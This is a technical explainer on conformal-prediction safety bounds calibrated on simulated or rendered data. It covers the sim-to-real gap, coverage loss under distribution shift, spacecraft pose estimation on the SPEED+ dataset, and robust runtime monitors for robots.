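# Safety bounds calibrated on simulated or synthetic data, and the claim that they hold in the field

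## What a calibrated bound promises, and what simulation adds to the argument

A calibrated safety bound is a limit on a system's error or failure rate that a developer computes from examples with known outcomes. The bound might be that a camera locates a docking target to within 20 centimetres in 90% of cases, or that a warehouse robot drops fewer than one object in a thousand. Developers cite such bounds in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. Real examples with known outcomes are often scarce, so many developers take examples from a simulator or a generative model instead. The bound then holds for simulated cases, and the safety case needs a separate argument that it also holds for real ones.

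### Why developers calibrate on simulated data

One reason to calibrate on simulated data is that it comes with labels. A label is the correct answer for a case, such as the true position of the object in a photograph. A simulator supplies it automatically, because the program has to place the object before it can draw the picture. Labelling a real photograph may take a survey instrument, a human expert or a laboratory, and in spacecraft navigation it may be impossible. In *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift*, Chenni, Rathinam and Aouada (2026) work on estimating a satellite's position and orientation from camera images, where reliable labels exist only for computer renderings.

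Rare failures are another reason to use simulation. The number of trials needed to show that a failure is rare grows in inverse proportion to the failure rate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the arithmetic for tests with no failures. If the true rate is 1%, a run of 299 clean trials has a probability below 5%, so 299 clean trials are reasonable evidence that the rate is below 1%. For a rate of one in 100,000, the same formula requires about 300,000 clean trials. Few organisations can label that many real cases, and collecting them is dangerous when a failure means a collision. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) reaches the same practical conclusion for AI components in general, and recommends combining statistical tests with simulated test cases.

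### The two claims in the safety argument

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (2022) gives a sample calculation for a system that recognises stop signs. The safety target is that the system overlooks at most 0.2% of them, with 99.99% confidence. On a test set of 100,000 images, the developer meets the target if the system overlooks fewer than 149 signs. The calculation assumes that the images are a representative sample of German public streets with stop signs. If a renderer had produced the images, the threshold would still be 149, but the 0.2% bound would apply to rendered streets, and the developer would need a further argument that it also holds on real ones.

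A safety argument built on simulated data therefore contains two claims. The calibration claim is that the bound holds for cases from the simulator. The representativeness claim is that the simulated cases match the operational domain in the respects that matter to the bound. The operational domain is the set of conditions in which the system will work, with the frequency of each. Kaur makes the same distinction between "statistical sufficiency" and "distributional validity". Extra simulated cases strengthen only the calibration claim. A million of them give a very precise estimate of the failure rate in the simulator, but they don't change the difference between that rate and the real one.

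Safety standards provide for the second claim. Under UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, an argument is valid only if valid evidence supports every claim, according to *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026). The *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) includes a separate argument about data in the safety case, with written requirements, a justification of those requirements and a validation step. Neither provision specifies how closely a simulator must match field conditions, which depends on how the developer computes the bound.

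### Split conformal prediction

Several of the bounds in use come from conformal prediction, a method that turns any model's output into a set or region containing the truth with a chosen probability. Its most common version is split conformal prediction. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, set it out in a few steps:

1. The developer trains a model f and then leaves it unchanged. A further n labelled cases, which played no part in training, form the calibration set.
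2. The developer chooses a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number saying how badly the label y fits the model's prediction for the input x. For a numerical prediction the usual choice is the size of the error, |y − f(x)|. Each calibration case gets its score.
3. The developer picks an acceptable miss rate α, for example 0.1, sorts the n scores in increasing order and takes the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold τ. The brackets mean rounding up.
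4. For a new input x, the prediction set consists of every label y whose score s(x, y) is at most τ.

With 1,000 calibration cases and α = 0.1, step 3 gives ⌈1,001 × 0.9⌉ = 901, so τ is the 901st smallest score. If the score is a position error and the 901st smallest error is 12 centimetres, the system draws a sphere of radius 12 centimetres around each new estimate.

The proof uses only the ranks of the scores. If the new case is no different in kind from the 1,000 calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places when all the scores are sorted together. It is at or below the threshold when it takes one of the lowest 901 places, which has probability 901/1,001, or just over 90%. This probability is the coverage, the share of cases in which the set contains the truth. In general, coverage is at least 1 − α, and if no two scores are equal, it is at most 1 − α +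 1/(n+1).

"No different in kind" here means that the data, including the new case, are exchangeable, as the rank argument requires. Data are exchangeable if reordering them does not change their joint distribution. This holds for independent draws from one distribution and for draws without replacement from a finite pool. The argument does not depend on the quality of the model. A bad model has large errors, which produce a large τ and therefore a region large enough to cover 90% of cases anyway.

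Two limits apply even when exchangeability holds. First, the guarantee is an average over cases. If 90% of a system's cases are easy and 10% are hard, coverage of 98% on the easy cases and 18% on the hard ones averages to 90%. That satisfies a 90% guarantee, although the region is nearly worthless in the hard cases, where an operator would want it. Second, the method needs a minimum amount of data. Bashari, Lotan and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference*, point out that if n + 1 is smaller than 1/α, the only set with the required coverage is the set of all possible answers. The method therefore needs at least 19 labelled cases for 95% coverage and at least 999 for 99.9%, and the need for that many makes simulated calibration sets tempting.

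The rank argument fails at its first step when the calibration set is simulated, because the calibration scores come from the simulator and the new score comes from the field. If the model makes larger errors on real inputs than on simulated ones, the new score tends to rank near the top, and it exceeds the threshold with probability greater than α.

### Two ways in which a simulator can be wrong

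The sim-to-real gap is any difference between simulated and real data that changes the quantity being bounded. It has two sources, which need different remedies. One is input mismatch, where situations occur more or less often in simulation than in the field. The other is response mismatch, where the same situation leads to a different outcome or error in simulation than in reality.

Suppose that in simulation a car's emergency brake fails to stop it in time in 0.1% of cases on dry roads and 2% on snow. If 1% of the simulated journeys have snow, the overall failure rate is about 0.12%. In a city with snow on 10% of journeys, the rate would be 0.29%. This is an input mismatch, and the developer can correct it by calculation, raising the weight of the snow cases from 1% to 10%. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* proposes this kind of correction. The method sorts the test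 cases into classes of conditions, compares each class's share of the test set with its modelled share of operation, and reweights the results.

If the simulated tyres also grip better than real ones, and the true failure rate on snow is 6%, then the rate in the city is 0.69%, but reweighting still gives 0.29%. Reweighting cannot reveal this response mismatch, because the simulated outcomes on snow are themselves wrong. It has the same limit in conformal prediction. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) describes earlier work by Tibshirani and others that restores coverage by reweighting the calibration cases. That method requires the relation between input and label to be the same in both settings, and the developer must know the relative frequency of each input in the two settings.

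For systems with cameras or other sensors, "the same situation" must mean the same state of the world, not the same pixels. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) distinguishes the distribution of conditions in the world from the distribution of sensor data those conditions produce. A simulator can have the right proportion of wet roads at dusk and still render the reflections incorrectly. By the definitions above, this is a response mismatch, because the simulator has the situation right but gives the wrong value for the model's error on it.

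Most checks of representativeness concern inputs. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency expects developers of machine-learning components to show that their data follow the distribution prescribed for the input space. In *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) turn this expectation into a procedure and apply it to simulated near-collisions between aircraft. They compare the simulated values of each input parameter with a target distribution using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are equal. They call a divergence below 0.05 excellent, 0.05 to 0.15 good, and 0.5 or more a failure, and state that these limits are their own engineering guidance, not the regulator's.

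The procedure is a reasonable test for input mismatch, but it is weaker without real-world data, which should supply the target distribution. Where there are none, it accepts a reference simulation, a physical assumption or expert judgement, and agreement between two simulators does not show that either matches the field. *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) handles sparse real data more cautiously, by treating the target distribution as uncertain and carrying that uncertainty into the result. Both methods compare conditions, so neither would detect a response mismatch.

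### How much coverage a mismatch can cost

There is a general limit on the damage. It uses the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. Write d for the total variation distance between the simulated scores and the field scores. Then

field coverage ≥ 1 − α − d.

Once the developer has fixed τ, "the score is at most τ" is a single event. Its probability can be at most d lower under the field distribution than under the simulated one, because d is the largest difference for any event. In simulation the event has probability at least 1 − α, on average over calibration sets, so in the field it has probability at least 1 − α − d. Correia and Louizos (2025) give the argument in this form in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*. Barber and colleagues had earlier proved a more general result,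 which also covers data whose distribution drifts from one case to the next. They add that, unless the developer knows more about the change, the distance alone does not show whether coverage will be too high or too low.

The distribution of scores has to match between simulation and the field, but the images or other inputs may differ. This matters in practice because the distance between two sets of images is usually enormous. If a classifier can tell renderings from photographs without error, the total variation distance between them is 1, and a bound computed from it would guarantee nothing. A score reduces each case to one number and discards every difference that doesn't affect the model's error. As Chenni and colleagues observe, synthetic images can look unlike real ones so long as the network errs on both in a similar way. The reverse is also possible and more dangerous. Renderings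 that a human viewer takes for photographs may still produce smaller errors than photographs do, so visual realism is weak evidence for the representativeness claim.

Nobody can compute d from simulated data and unlabelled field data alone, because a score compares a prediction with the true label, which unlabelled data lack. Correia and Louizos partly solve this problem for classification. A developer can compute the score of every possible class for an unlabelled image, and the true score must lie between the smallest and the largest of them. This gives an upper limit on the loss of coverage (averaged over all values of α) without field labels, but Correia and Louizos concede that the limit can be loose.

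A developer with enough field labels to estimate d could use them as the calibration set and drop the simulator. At moderate coverage levels, that may be the best option. *Diagnosing and narrowing the simulation-to-real gap in powder X-ray diffraction* (2026) gives an example from materials science, using a model that predicts a crystal's formation energy. A 90% interval calibrated on synthetic data covered too few real measured spectra. Recalibrating on 49 real structures, without changing the predictor, raised coverage on separate real cases to at least 90%. Although 49 cases are ample for a 90% bound, a 99.9% bound would need far more.

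### A worked example

Suppose that scores are normally distributed with variance 1 in both settings, with mean 0 in simulation and 0.5 in the field. (Scores can be negative because only their order matters.) The field scores are then worse by half a standard deviation. The two bell curves cross at 0.25, and the event whose probability differs most between them is a score below 0.25. Its probability is 0.599 in simulation and 0.401 in the field, so d is about 0.197. The results below assume a calibration set large enough for sampling error to be negligible.

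| Coverage in simulation | Threshold | Misses in simulation | Misses in the field | Misses the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.28 | 10% | 21.7% | 29.7% |
| 99% | 2.33 | 1% | 3.4% | 20.7% |
| 99.9% | 3.09 | 0.1% | 0.48% | 19.8% |

At the 90% level, true field coverage is about 78% and the bound guarantees about 70%, which is pessimistic but still informative. At the 99.9% level, the system misses 0.48% of field cases, nearly five times the rate in simulation, and the bound guarantees only about 80% coverage. That guarantee allows failures in about one in five cases, so it can't support a safety case that has to show a failure rate below one in a thousand.

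The bound is this weak because d counts disagreement anywhere in the distribution. Here the disagreement is greatest in the middle, among ordinary cases, while rare failures depend on the far tail. No proof can improve the bound without more information, because another field distribution could have the same d of 0.197 and put all of the displaced probability just beyond the threshold, in which case the system would miss 19.8% of cases. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) replaces total variation with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which compares the distributions only on events of the form "the score is at most t" and is often much smaller. This does not tighten the bound in our example, because the event with the largest disagreement already has that form and both distances equal 0.197.

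To guarantee a miss rate of 0.2% from a simulated rate of 0.1%, a developer would have to show that d is at most 0.001. Estimating even a single proportion near one half with a standard error of 0.001 takes 250,000 observations. A developer who turned to simulation because labelled field cases were scarce is unlikely to have enough of them for this check.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two normal distributions in the example is 0.125 in natural logarithms, which falls in the "good" band of Stefani and colleagues' scale. They designed the scale for input parameters, not scores, so this is not an error on their part. But the example shows that a difference that looks minor on a general measure of similarity can multiply a rare failure rate by five.

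### Four ways of dealing with the gap

Developers respond to this problem in four ways, which differ mainly in how much real data they require.

The easiest approach is to transfer the bound without correction and rely entirely on the claim that the simulated data are representative of the field. When Chenni and colleagues tested this on photographs of a spacecraft mock-up, regions with a nominal coverage of 90% had an actual coverage of 80.4% under one kind of lighting and 66.0% under another.

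A developer can instead assume that d is no larger than some figure and raise the threshold to compensate. If d is 0.197, the developer has to calibrate at 94.7% to be sure of 75% coverage. However, the assumed d has to be smaller than the acceptable miss rate. For 90% coverage with the same d, the developer would have to calibrate at 109.7%, which no finite threshold can achieve. The assumed figure for d also needs its own evidence.

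Correcting the simulated result with paired real data takes more work. The developer runs a modest number of cases both in reality and in the simulator, measures the average difference between the outcomes, and adjusts the result from the larger simulated sample by that amount, as in prediction-powered inference. This narrows the representativeness claim, because the simulator no longer has to be accurate, but the paired cases must still be a fair sample of the operational domain.

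The remaining strategy uses real data to limit the harm that synthetic data can do. Bashari and colleagues compute a threshold from a large synthetic set and use it if it lies between two scores from a small real calibration set. Otherwise, they use the nearer of those two scores. Coverage then has a floor, for example 80%, however poor the synthetic data are, provided that the real cases are exchangeable with those in the field. Good synthetic data bring coverage close to the higher target, and in their experiments the method was already useful with 15 real cases.

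## Spacecraft navigation: error regions calibrated on rendered images

A spacecraft that repairs or removes another satellite must know the target's pose, its position and orientation relative to the approaching craft. Dead satellites and debris send no signals and carry no markers, so the approaching craft must estimate the pose from its own sensors, often a single camera. A wrong estimate at close range can cause a collision, so the safety case needs a bound on the error. Satellites rarely come that close to each other, so developers must train and calibrate on renderings. One public dataset lets them check the resulting bounds against photographs.

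### The SPEED+ dataset

*SPEED+* (Park, Märtens and colleagues, 2021) contains 59,960 labelled renderings of Tango, a satellite from the PRISMA mission, and 9,531 photographs of a half-scale mockup in a Stanford University laboratory. One robot arm holds the mockup, another holds the camera, and a tracking system records where both are to provide the true pose. In the 6,740 "lightbox" photographs, diffuse panels imitate soft light reflected by the Earth. In the 2,791 "sunlamp" photographs, an arc lamp imitates direct sunlight and produces glare, hard shadows and overexposed areas.

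The synthetic images and photographs in SPEED+ match in geometry but not in appearance. Park and colleagues took the photographs first, then rendered the synthetic images with the laboratory camera's calibrated parameters and a range of positions that covers the photographed ones. However, the mockup's surfaces and the laboratory light look different from the computer graphics. For poses, there is therefore little input mismatch between renderings and photographs but a large response mismatch. This makes SPEED+ an unusually clean test, because harder poses cannot explain a loss of coverage.

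Park and colleagues removed sunlamp photographs by hand if the reflections were so strong that a person could not even roughly judge the pose. A spacecraft in orbit cannot choose its lighting, so results on the remaining photographs are probably optimistic.

### From keypoints to a set of poses

Chenni and colleagues, whose headline result appeared in the previous section, use a method by Yang and Pavone (2023), in *Object Pose Estimation with Statistical Guarantees*. A neural network looks for 11 keypoints, which are fixed points on the satellite such as corners and antennas. For each keypoint it produces a heatmap, which gives every pixel a probability of being the keypoint's location. Write q_k for the most probable pixel for keypoint k, p_k for its probability, and y_k for the true location. The nonconformity score of an image is

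s = the largest of p_k × ‖y_k − q_k‖ over all 11 keypoints.

Each term is the error in pixels multiplied by the network's confidence, so the score is highest when the network misplaces a keypoint with high confidence. The worst keypoint determines the image's score.

Split conformal prediction then gives a threshold τ. If the score is at most τ, every true keypoint lies within τ/p_k pixels of its predicted location, so the prediction set is a disk of that radius around each predicted keypoint. If τ is 2, a keypoint with a peak probability of 0.2 gets a disk with a radius of 10 pixels, and one with a peak of 0.05 gets a radius of 40. If calibration and test images are exchangeable, the probability that all 11 disks contain their true keypoints is at least 1 − α.

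The last step turns the disks into a pose set, the set of all poses that would place all 11 keypoints inside their disks. The true pose places every keypoint at its true position, so the pose set contains the true pose exactly when the disks contain all the true keypoints. A 90% guarantee for the disks is therefore also a 90% guarantee for the pose set.

Sometimes no pose of a rigid satellite fits all the disks, so the set is empty. The software can treat an empty set as a warning and reject the image. If the set is not empty but leaves out the true pose, nothing in the output shows the error. Chenni and colleagues call this a silent failure.

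Even with perfect renderings, the guarantee would be limited in this application. Yang and Pavone point out that exchangeability typically fails when the calibration images are frames of a single video, because neighbouring frames resemble each other. Images taken during an approach to a satellite are also frames of a video, and errors may cluster during a few minutes of bad light. An average coverage of 90% would not reveal that clustering.

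### Coverage on the photographs

Chenni and colleagues trained their network on renderings, calibrated it on other renderings, and tested it on all the photographs.

| Nominal coverage | Photographs | Actual coverage | Empty sets | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Lightbox | 80.4% | 11.6% | 8.0% |
| 90% | Sunlamp | 66.0% | 15.9% | 18.1% |
| 80% | Lightbox | 31.2% | 27.5% | 41.3% |
| 80% | Sunlamp | 10.6% | 48.5% | 40.9% |
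| 70% | Lightbox | 10.4% | 46.1% | 43.5% |
| 70% | Sunlamp | 1.5% | 72.4% | 26.0% |

At a nominal 95%, the procedure worked, covering 96.6% of lightbox photographs and 96.8% of sunlamp photographs. As the nominal level is lowered, however, actual coverage falls much faster. The photographs' scores explain both results. About 15% of renderings score between the 80% and 95% thresholds, but 86% of sunlamp photographs do. Most photographs are thus harder for the network than a typical rendering but easier than the worst few per cent of renderings, so lowering the threshold from the 95% level to the 80% level leaves most of them uncovered.

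The good result at 95% is therefore no evidence that calibration on renderings transfers to photographs, and a developer who had tested only that level would have wrongly concluded that it does. The band also implies a total variation distance of at least about 0.71 between the two sets of scores, so the general bound could guarantee at most 19% coverage at a nominal 90%.

For an operator, how misses divide between empty sets and silent failures matters more than coverage alone. If the operator rejects every image with an empty set and trusts the rest, then at a nominal 90%, about 9% of the trusted sets on lightbox and 22% on sunlamp leave out the true pose. At a nominal 80%, the share on sunlamp is 79%. Silent failures on sunlamp are less common at a nominal 70%, but only because the smaller disks leave most sets empty.

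### A simpler network with much lower coverage

In the preprint *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification*, Dolgov (2026), an independent researcher, measured the same effect with a deliberately simple system that has no keypoints. ResNet-50, a standard network pretrained on ordinary photographs, reduces each image to 2,048 numbers called features. A small added network, the head, converts these features into a position and an orientation.

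Dolgov trained four versions on 28,000 renderings each. Training changed only the head in two of them, and also changed the last stage of the pretrained network in the other two. One version of each kind used augmentation, meaning random changes to the training images, here in brightness, contrast, blur, noise and artificial glare. Dolgov trained every version three times with different random seeds, then calibrated it on 1,000 further renderings. The score for rotation was the angle between the estimated and true orientation, so the 90% region is a cone of fixed width around each estimate.

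| Version | Half-angle of the cone (radians) | Coverage on lightbox | Coverage on sunlamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, no augmentation | 2.16–2.30 | 63.6–71.0% | 53.4–59.1% |
| Frozen, augmentation | 2.37–2.42 | 75.1–76.3% | 69.8–71.0% |
| Last stage trained, no augmentation | 0.46–0.54 | 21.5–26.7% | 9.0–12.9% |
| Last stage trained, augmentation | 0.48–0.58 | 32.6–38.0% | 12.6–15.4% |

On new renderings, all four versions covered between 88% and 92% of rotation errors. This is normal variation around 90%, since using a calibration set of 1,000 images alone makes coverage vary with a standard deviation of about one percentage point. The losses of coverage on photographs are much larger than that. For the version with a trained last stage and no augmentation, restoring 90% coverage on sunlamp would take a cone with a half-angle of about 2.8 radians (160 degrees), which contains about 78%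 of all possible orientations.

The frozen versions have higher coverage only because their cones are so wide. Even on renderings, the cones include 42–56% of all orientations, which is too imprecise for navigation. Training the last stage reduced the mean rotation error on sunlamp from about 2.0 to 1.5 radians, but coverage fell from more than half to about a tenth. This happened because the cone's width depends on errors on renderings, which shrank much faster than errors on photographs. Developers can therefore make a model more accurate on both renderings and photographs while making its bound less valid in the field.

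### Why gains on renderings carried over unevenly

Dolgov also tested which improvements on renderings carried over to the photographs. Increasing the training set from 4,000 to 28,000 images and using richer features reduced the mean rotation error on renderings from 1.65 to 1.03 radians (random guessing gives about 2.21). The error fell from 1.96 to 1.76 on lightbox, but only from 2.04 to 1.99 on sunlamp, a change too small to distinguish from variation between seeds. Training the last stage then reduced the error on renderings from 1.03 to 0.32 radians, and 83% of that gain appeared on lightbox and 63% on sunlamp.

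A likely reason is that a frozen network extracts the same features however many renderings the head sees. Extra renderings help the head learn which features go with which pose in rendered images, but many of those relations do not hold in photographs. Training the network's last stage changes the features themselves. Dolgov tested whether the gain came from the network's normalisation statistics (averages it uses to rescale its internal signals) rather than its new weights. Updating only those statistics made the frozen version worse on both renderings and photographs, so they do not explain the gain by themselves.

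The effect of augmentation depended on the kind of light. With the last stage trained, augmentation reduced the mean error on lightbox from 1.17 to 0.99 radians, with improvement in all three runs. On sunlamp it improved two runs and made one worse. The random changes were smooth, like diffuse light, whereas the arc lamp creates bright reflections, sharp shadows and saturated pixels. Dolgov had also expected blur and noise to be harmful on sunlamp, but removing them gave no clear result, so this part of the explanation remains a hypothesis. He wrote down his decision rules before opening the results of these later experiments, although only in his own repository. He softened several claims when the rules required it.

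Adapting the models to unlabelled photographs did not make the bound hold. Dolgov updated the last stage's normalisation statistics on half of the photographs and tested on the other half. The error fell for every trained model, but coverage reached only 24–40% on lightbox and 11–20% on sunlamp, because the cone's width was still calibrated on the renderings.

### Why the two studies differ

At a nominal 90% on the same sunlamp photographs, Chenni and colleagues measured 66.0% coverage, while Dolgov's more accurate versions reached 9–15%. One obvious difference is the accuracy of the networks. The average pose that Chenni and colleagues compute from their pose sets has a median rotation error of under three degrees on photographs, even with their widest regions. The median errors for Dolgov's more accurate versions range from about 40 to 88 degrees, and he describes his system as a diagnostic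 baseline that is not intended for flight.

The keypoint method's score makes the disks grow when the heatmap peaks are lower, so a network that is less confident on photographs produces larger regions, whereas Dolgov's score gives a cone of the same width for every image, however unusual.

It is less clear whether keypoints themselves help. When Park and colleagues tested three networks trained on renderings, the mean orientation error of the one with heatmaps rose from 1.5 degrees on renderings to 48 degrees on sunlamp. The error rose from 3.7 to 81 degrees for a network that outputs keypoint coordinates directly, and from 7.8 to 93 degrees for one that classifies orientations. They took this as a hint that heatmaps are more robust. Keypoints showed no advantage in a 2019 competition that Dolgov points to, which used an earlier version of the dataset. On photographs, the errors of keypoint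 methods with a geometric solver grew by factors of 4.8 to 40, and those of the other methods by 2.7 to 24.

The two studies differ in all these respects at once, so nobody can say how much each difference contributes. Dolgov's four versions are better evidence about the nature of the gap. They share a renderer, a set of photographs and a score, yet coverage on sunlamp ranges from 9% to 71%. The gap depends on the network, the score and the chosen coverage level as well as the simulator, and any claim that the simulated data are representative has to name all of them.

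If the network is retrained, the claim that its error regions hold in flight needs to be checked again. *Bridging the Domain Gap for Flight-Ready Spaceborne Vision* (Park and D'Amico, 2024) describes a proposal to continue training in orbit, using pose estimates from the navigation filter in place of true labels. This may well improve accuracy, but a threshold set before launch would have been calibrated for the earlier version of the network.

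### Why reweighting does not solve the problem

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, developed the method of reweighting calibration cases that the previous section mentioned. Weighted conformal prediction, as they call it, gives each input x a weight w(x), which is the likelihood ratio, or how probable x is in the field divided by how probable it is in the calibration data. In ordinary split conformal prediction all cases count equally. Here calibration case i counts for the share

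w(x_i) / (w(x_1) + … + w(x_n) + w(x)),

where x is the new input. The new input has a share too, and because its score is unknown, the method treats that score as infinite. The threshold is the smallest score at which the accumulated shares reach 1 − α.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 noise measurements of aircraft wing sections, with five input variables. When they artificially shifted the inputs, ordinary 90% intervals covered only 82.2% of cases. Weighting with the true ratio raised coverage to 90.8%. When they instead estimated the ratio by training a classifier to tell calibration inputs from field inputs, which requires no field labels, coverage was 91.0%.

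The guarantee requires a known likelihood ratio, the same relation between input and label in both settings, and overlap, meaning that every kind of input that occurs in the field must also be possible in the calibration data. The second condition is reasonable for images of a satellite, since a clear picture shows the same pose whether a camera took it or a computer rendered it.

Dolgov judges that the renderings and photographs barely overlap. If so, a good classifier could separate them almost perfectly, and every rendering would receive a weight near zero and the new photograph a huge one. Once the photograph's share of the total weight exceeds α, the threshold is infinite and the pose set contains every possible pose, which satisfies the guarantee but is useless. Tibshirani and colleagues met a mild form of this problem even with five variables. One of their classifiers sometimes gave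 a probability of 1 that an input came from the field, which implied an infinite weight, so they had to cap its estimates.

Even where there is some overlap, uneven weights reduce the effective sample size. A common rule of thumb estimates it as the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. If 10 of 1,000 renderings have weight 100 and the others have weight 1, the effective sample size is only about 39 images.

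A developer could instead compute weights from the satellite's distance and orientation, for which the renderings and photographs overlap well. But in SPEED+, similar distances and orientations already occur with similar frequencies in both sets, so the weights would be close to 1 and the threshold would hardly change. Reweighting cannot correct the remaining response mismatch.

### Calibrating on translated renderings

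Chenni and colleagues change the calibration images themselves. They use image translation, in which a neural network gives an image the look of another collection while keeping its content. The procedure runs as follows:

1. For each kind of lighting, they train a translation model on renderings and unlabelled photographs. The two collections need not show the same poses.
2. They translate every calibration rendering into the style of the photographs and keep its original pose label.
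3. They run the unchanged keypoint network on the translated images, compute the scores with the original labels, and take the threshold from these scores.
4. They apply this threshold to the photographs.

The labels remain correct as long as translation changes only colour, texture and light, because the pose depends on geometry. If the model moved an antenna by 20 pixels, the label would be wrong by 20 pixels. Chenni and colleagues tried two models. CycleGAN discourages such changes by translating each image back and penalising differences from the original, while DUNIT translates the satellite separately from the background. In the examples they show, the outline and antennas stay in place. An occasional error would usually raise the scores and enlarge the disks, so the bound would more often be too loose than unsafe.

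At a nominal level of 90%, coverage rose to 93.5–93.6% on lightbox and 92.4–92.9% on sunlamp. At nominal levels from 70% to 90%, silent failures fell from up to 43.5% of photographs to at most 3.3%. The two translation models gave almost the same coverage, which suggests that the repair does not depend on one particular model.

Translation did not make the score distributions match, however. With CycleGAN, coverage on lightbox was 92.1% at a nominal 70%, 93.6% at 90% and 94.5% at 95%. If the translated images had the same score distribution as the photographs, coverage would be close to the nominal levels. Most photographs are much easier for the network than their translated counterparts, but about 5% are so hard that none of the thresholds covers them. The mismatch is safe at 70% and 90%, where coverage exceeds the nominal level. It is slightly unsafe at 95%, where coverage on sunlamp also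 fell short, at 93.7%. Safety cases often need 99% or more, and raising the nominal level from 90% to 95% increased coverage by less than one percentage point on either set of photographs.

### The price of the repair

The regions are much larger with translated renderings. In Chenni and colleagues' example photographs at a nominal 90% level, the median radius of the disks is about 11 pixels with ordinary renderings and 86 to 111 pixels with translated ones, so the area grows by a factor of roughly 60 to 100. The system's single best estimate also becomes less accurate, because it is an average of poses drawn from the disks. With CycleGAN, the median position error at the 90% level increased from 2.6 to 11.8 centimetres on lightbox and from 4.2 to 11.8 on sunlamp. Chenni and colleagues recommend a nominal level below 90%, where the disks are smaller and actual coverage remains high, but that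 advice relies on actual coverage staying above the nominal level.

Large disks also explain the earlier exception at a nominal 95%. On a fixed set of photographs, raising the threshold can never lower coverage. At that level, ordinary renderings gave higher coverage than translated ones, so their threshold must have been even higher. The network evidently fails so badly on the worst renderings that the 95% threshold covers nearly everything.

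The method also needs photographs before the mission. Chenni and colleagues trained their translation models on photographs from the same sets they used for testing, which they acknowledge is a favourable setting. The European Space Agency states on the page for a 2021 competition using this dataset that developers would not normally have such images before deployment. Park and D'Amico likewise note that flight images become available only once the spacecraft reaches its target. A developer could photograph a mockup on the ground, but the translated images would lack any lighting conditions missing from those photographs.

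The result has no formal guarantee, because nobody can measure the remaining distance between the two sets of scores without labelled photographs. The 92–94% was observed with one satellite, one network and two kinds of laboratory light.

The photographs show a mockup, not a satellite in orbit. Park and D'Amico note that the mockup differs from the real spacecraft in its materials and surfaces, and that the wear on cameras and satellites in space is hard to model beforehand. The dataset's creators compared the mockup with 25 photographs of Tango in flight. One of their networks, trained on renderings, had a similar distribution of errors on images of each, and they concluded that the mockup is a workable substitute for testing robustness.

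Another of their results makes this less certain. When they randomised the textures of the training images, the network's mean orientation error fell by 19% on lightbox, 22% on sunlamp and 76% on the flight photographs. Its mean position error fell on both sets of mockup photographs but rose in flight, from 2.64 to 4.06 metres. Improvement on the mockup thus predicted the change in flight poorly, although there were only 25 flight photographs. If the true coverage in orbit were 90%, an estimate from 25 independent photographs would have a standard error of six percentage points, more than the margin by which the translated calibration exceeded its target.

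## A robot monitor with an allowance for the difference between simulator and world

A developer who expects to lose some coverage in the field can raise the threshold in advance to compensate. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023) do this in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* for a runtime monitor, software that tracks a robot in operation and predicts whether it will break a safety rule. They calibrate the monitor on simulated runs and assume that runs in deployment differ from these by no more than a stated amount. This gives a formal guarantee, unlike the calibration on translated renderings in spacecraft navigation, but the guarantee holds only if the actual difference is within that amount.

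### How the monitor works

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for rules about how measured quantities change over time, such as "the aircraft stays at or above 60 feet for the next 105 time steps". It also assigns each run a robustness value, which is positive if the run satisfies the rule, negative if it breaks the rule, and further from zero when the margin is wider. If the aircraft's lowest altitude during those steps is 72 feet, the robustness is 12.

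Partway through a run, the monitor has a record of the robot's movements so far, and a neural network predicts the rest. In the direct algorithm, the monitor computes the robustness of the predicted run and subtracts a safety margin. Split conformal prediction sets the margin, using predicted minus actual robustness as the nonconformity score, so overly optimistic predictions get high scores. If the predicted robustness is 12 and the margin is 5, the monitor reports that the actual robustness is at least 7, with a chosen probability such as 80%. If this lower bound is positive, the monitor predicts that the robot will keep the rule.

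The 80% is an average over all runs, including those where the monitor reports a negative value. If only 40% of runs get a positive value, up to half of those runs could break the rule without violating the guarantee. An operator who acts only on positive values would need a separate estimate of how often those values are wrong.

The direct algorithm gives a single number for the whole rule, so it cannot show which part the robot is likely to break. The indirect algorithm bounds each part of the rule at each future time step and combines the results. One version draws a region around each predicted position and takes the worst value within it, while another bounds the error in each part of the rule directly. Both are more cautious than the direct algorithm because one threshold must cover the largest scaled error over all the time steps.

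An earlier indirect method instead divided the permitted failure probability among the time steps. With 13 future steps and a total of 20%, each step gets about 1.5%, which would be too little to allow for even a small difference between simulation and deployment.

### From an assumed difference to a higher threshold

The calculation comes from *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020), which measures the difference between two distributions with an f-divergence. For each possible score, r is the probability density in the field divided by the density in simulation. Where the two distributions agree, r is 1. A convex function f, with f(1) = 0, turns each ratio into a penalty, and the f-divergence is the average penalty over the simulated scores. The choice f(r) = ½|r − 1| gives the total variation distance, and f(r) = r ln r gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

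Suppose that a threshold covers a share β of simulated cases and a share z of field cases. Each case is either covered or missed, so for this purpose the two distributions reduce to the pairs (β, 1 − β) and (z, 1 − z). Grouping cases in this way can never increase an f-divergence. If the original distributions differ by at most ε, then

β f(z/β) + (1 − β) f((1 − z)/(1 − β)) ≤ ε.

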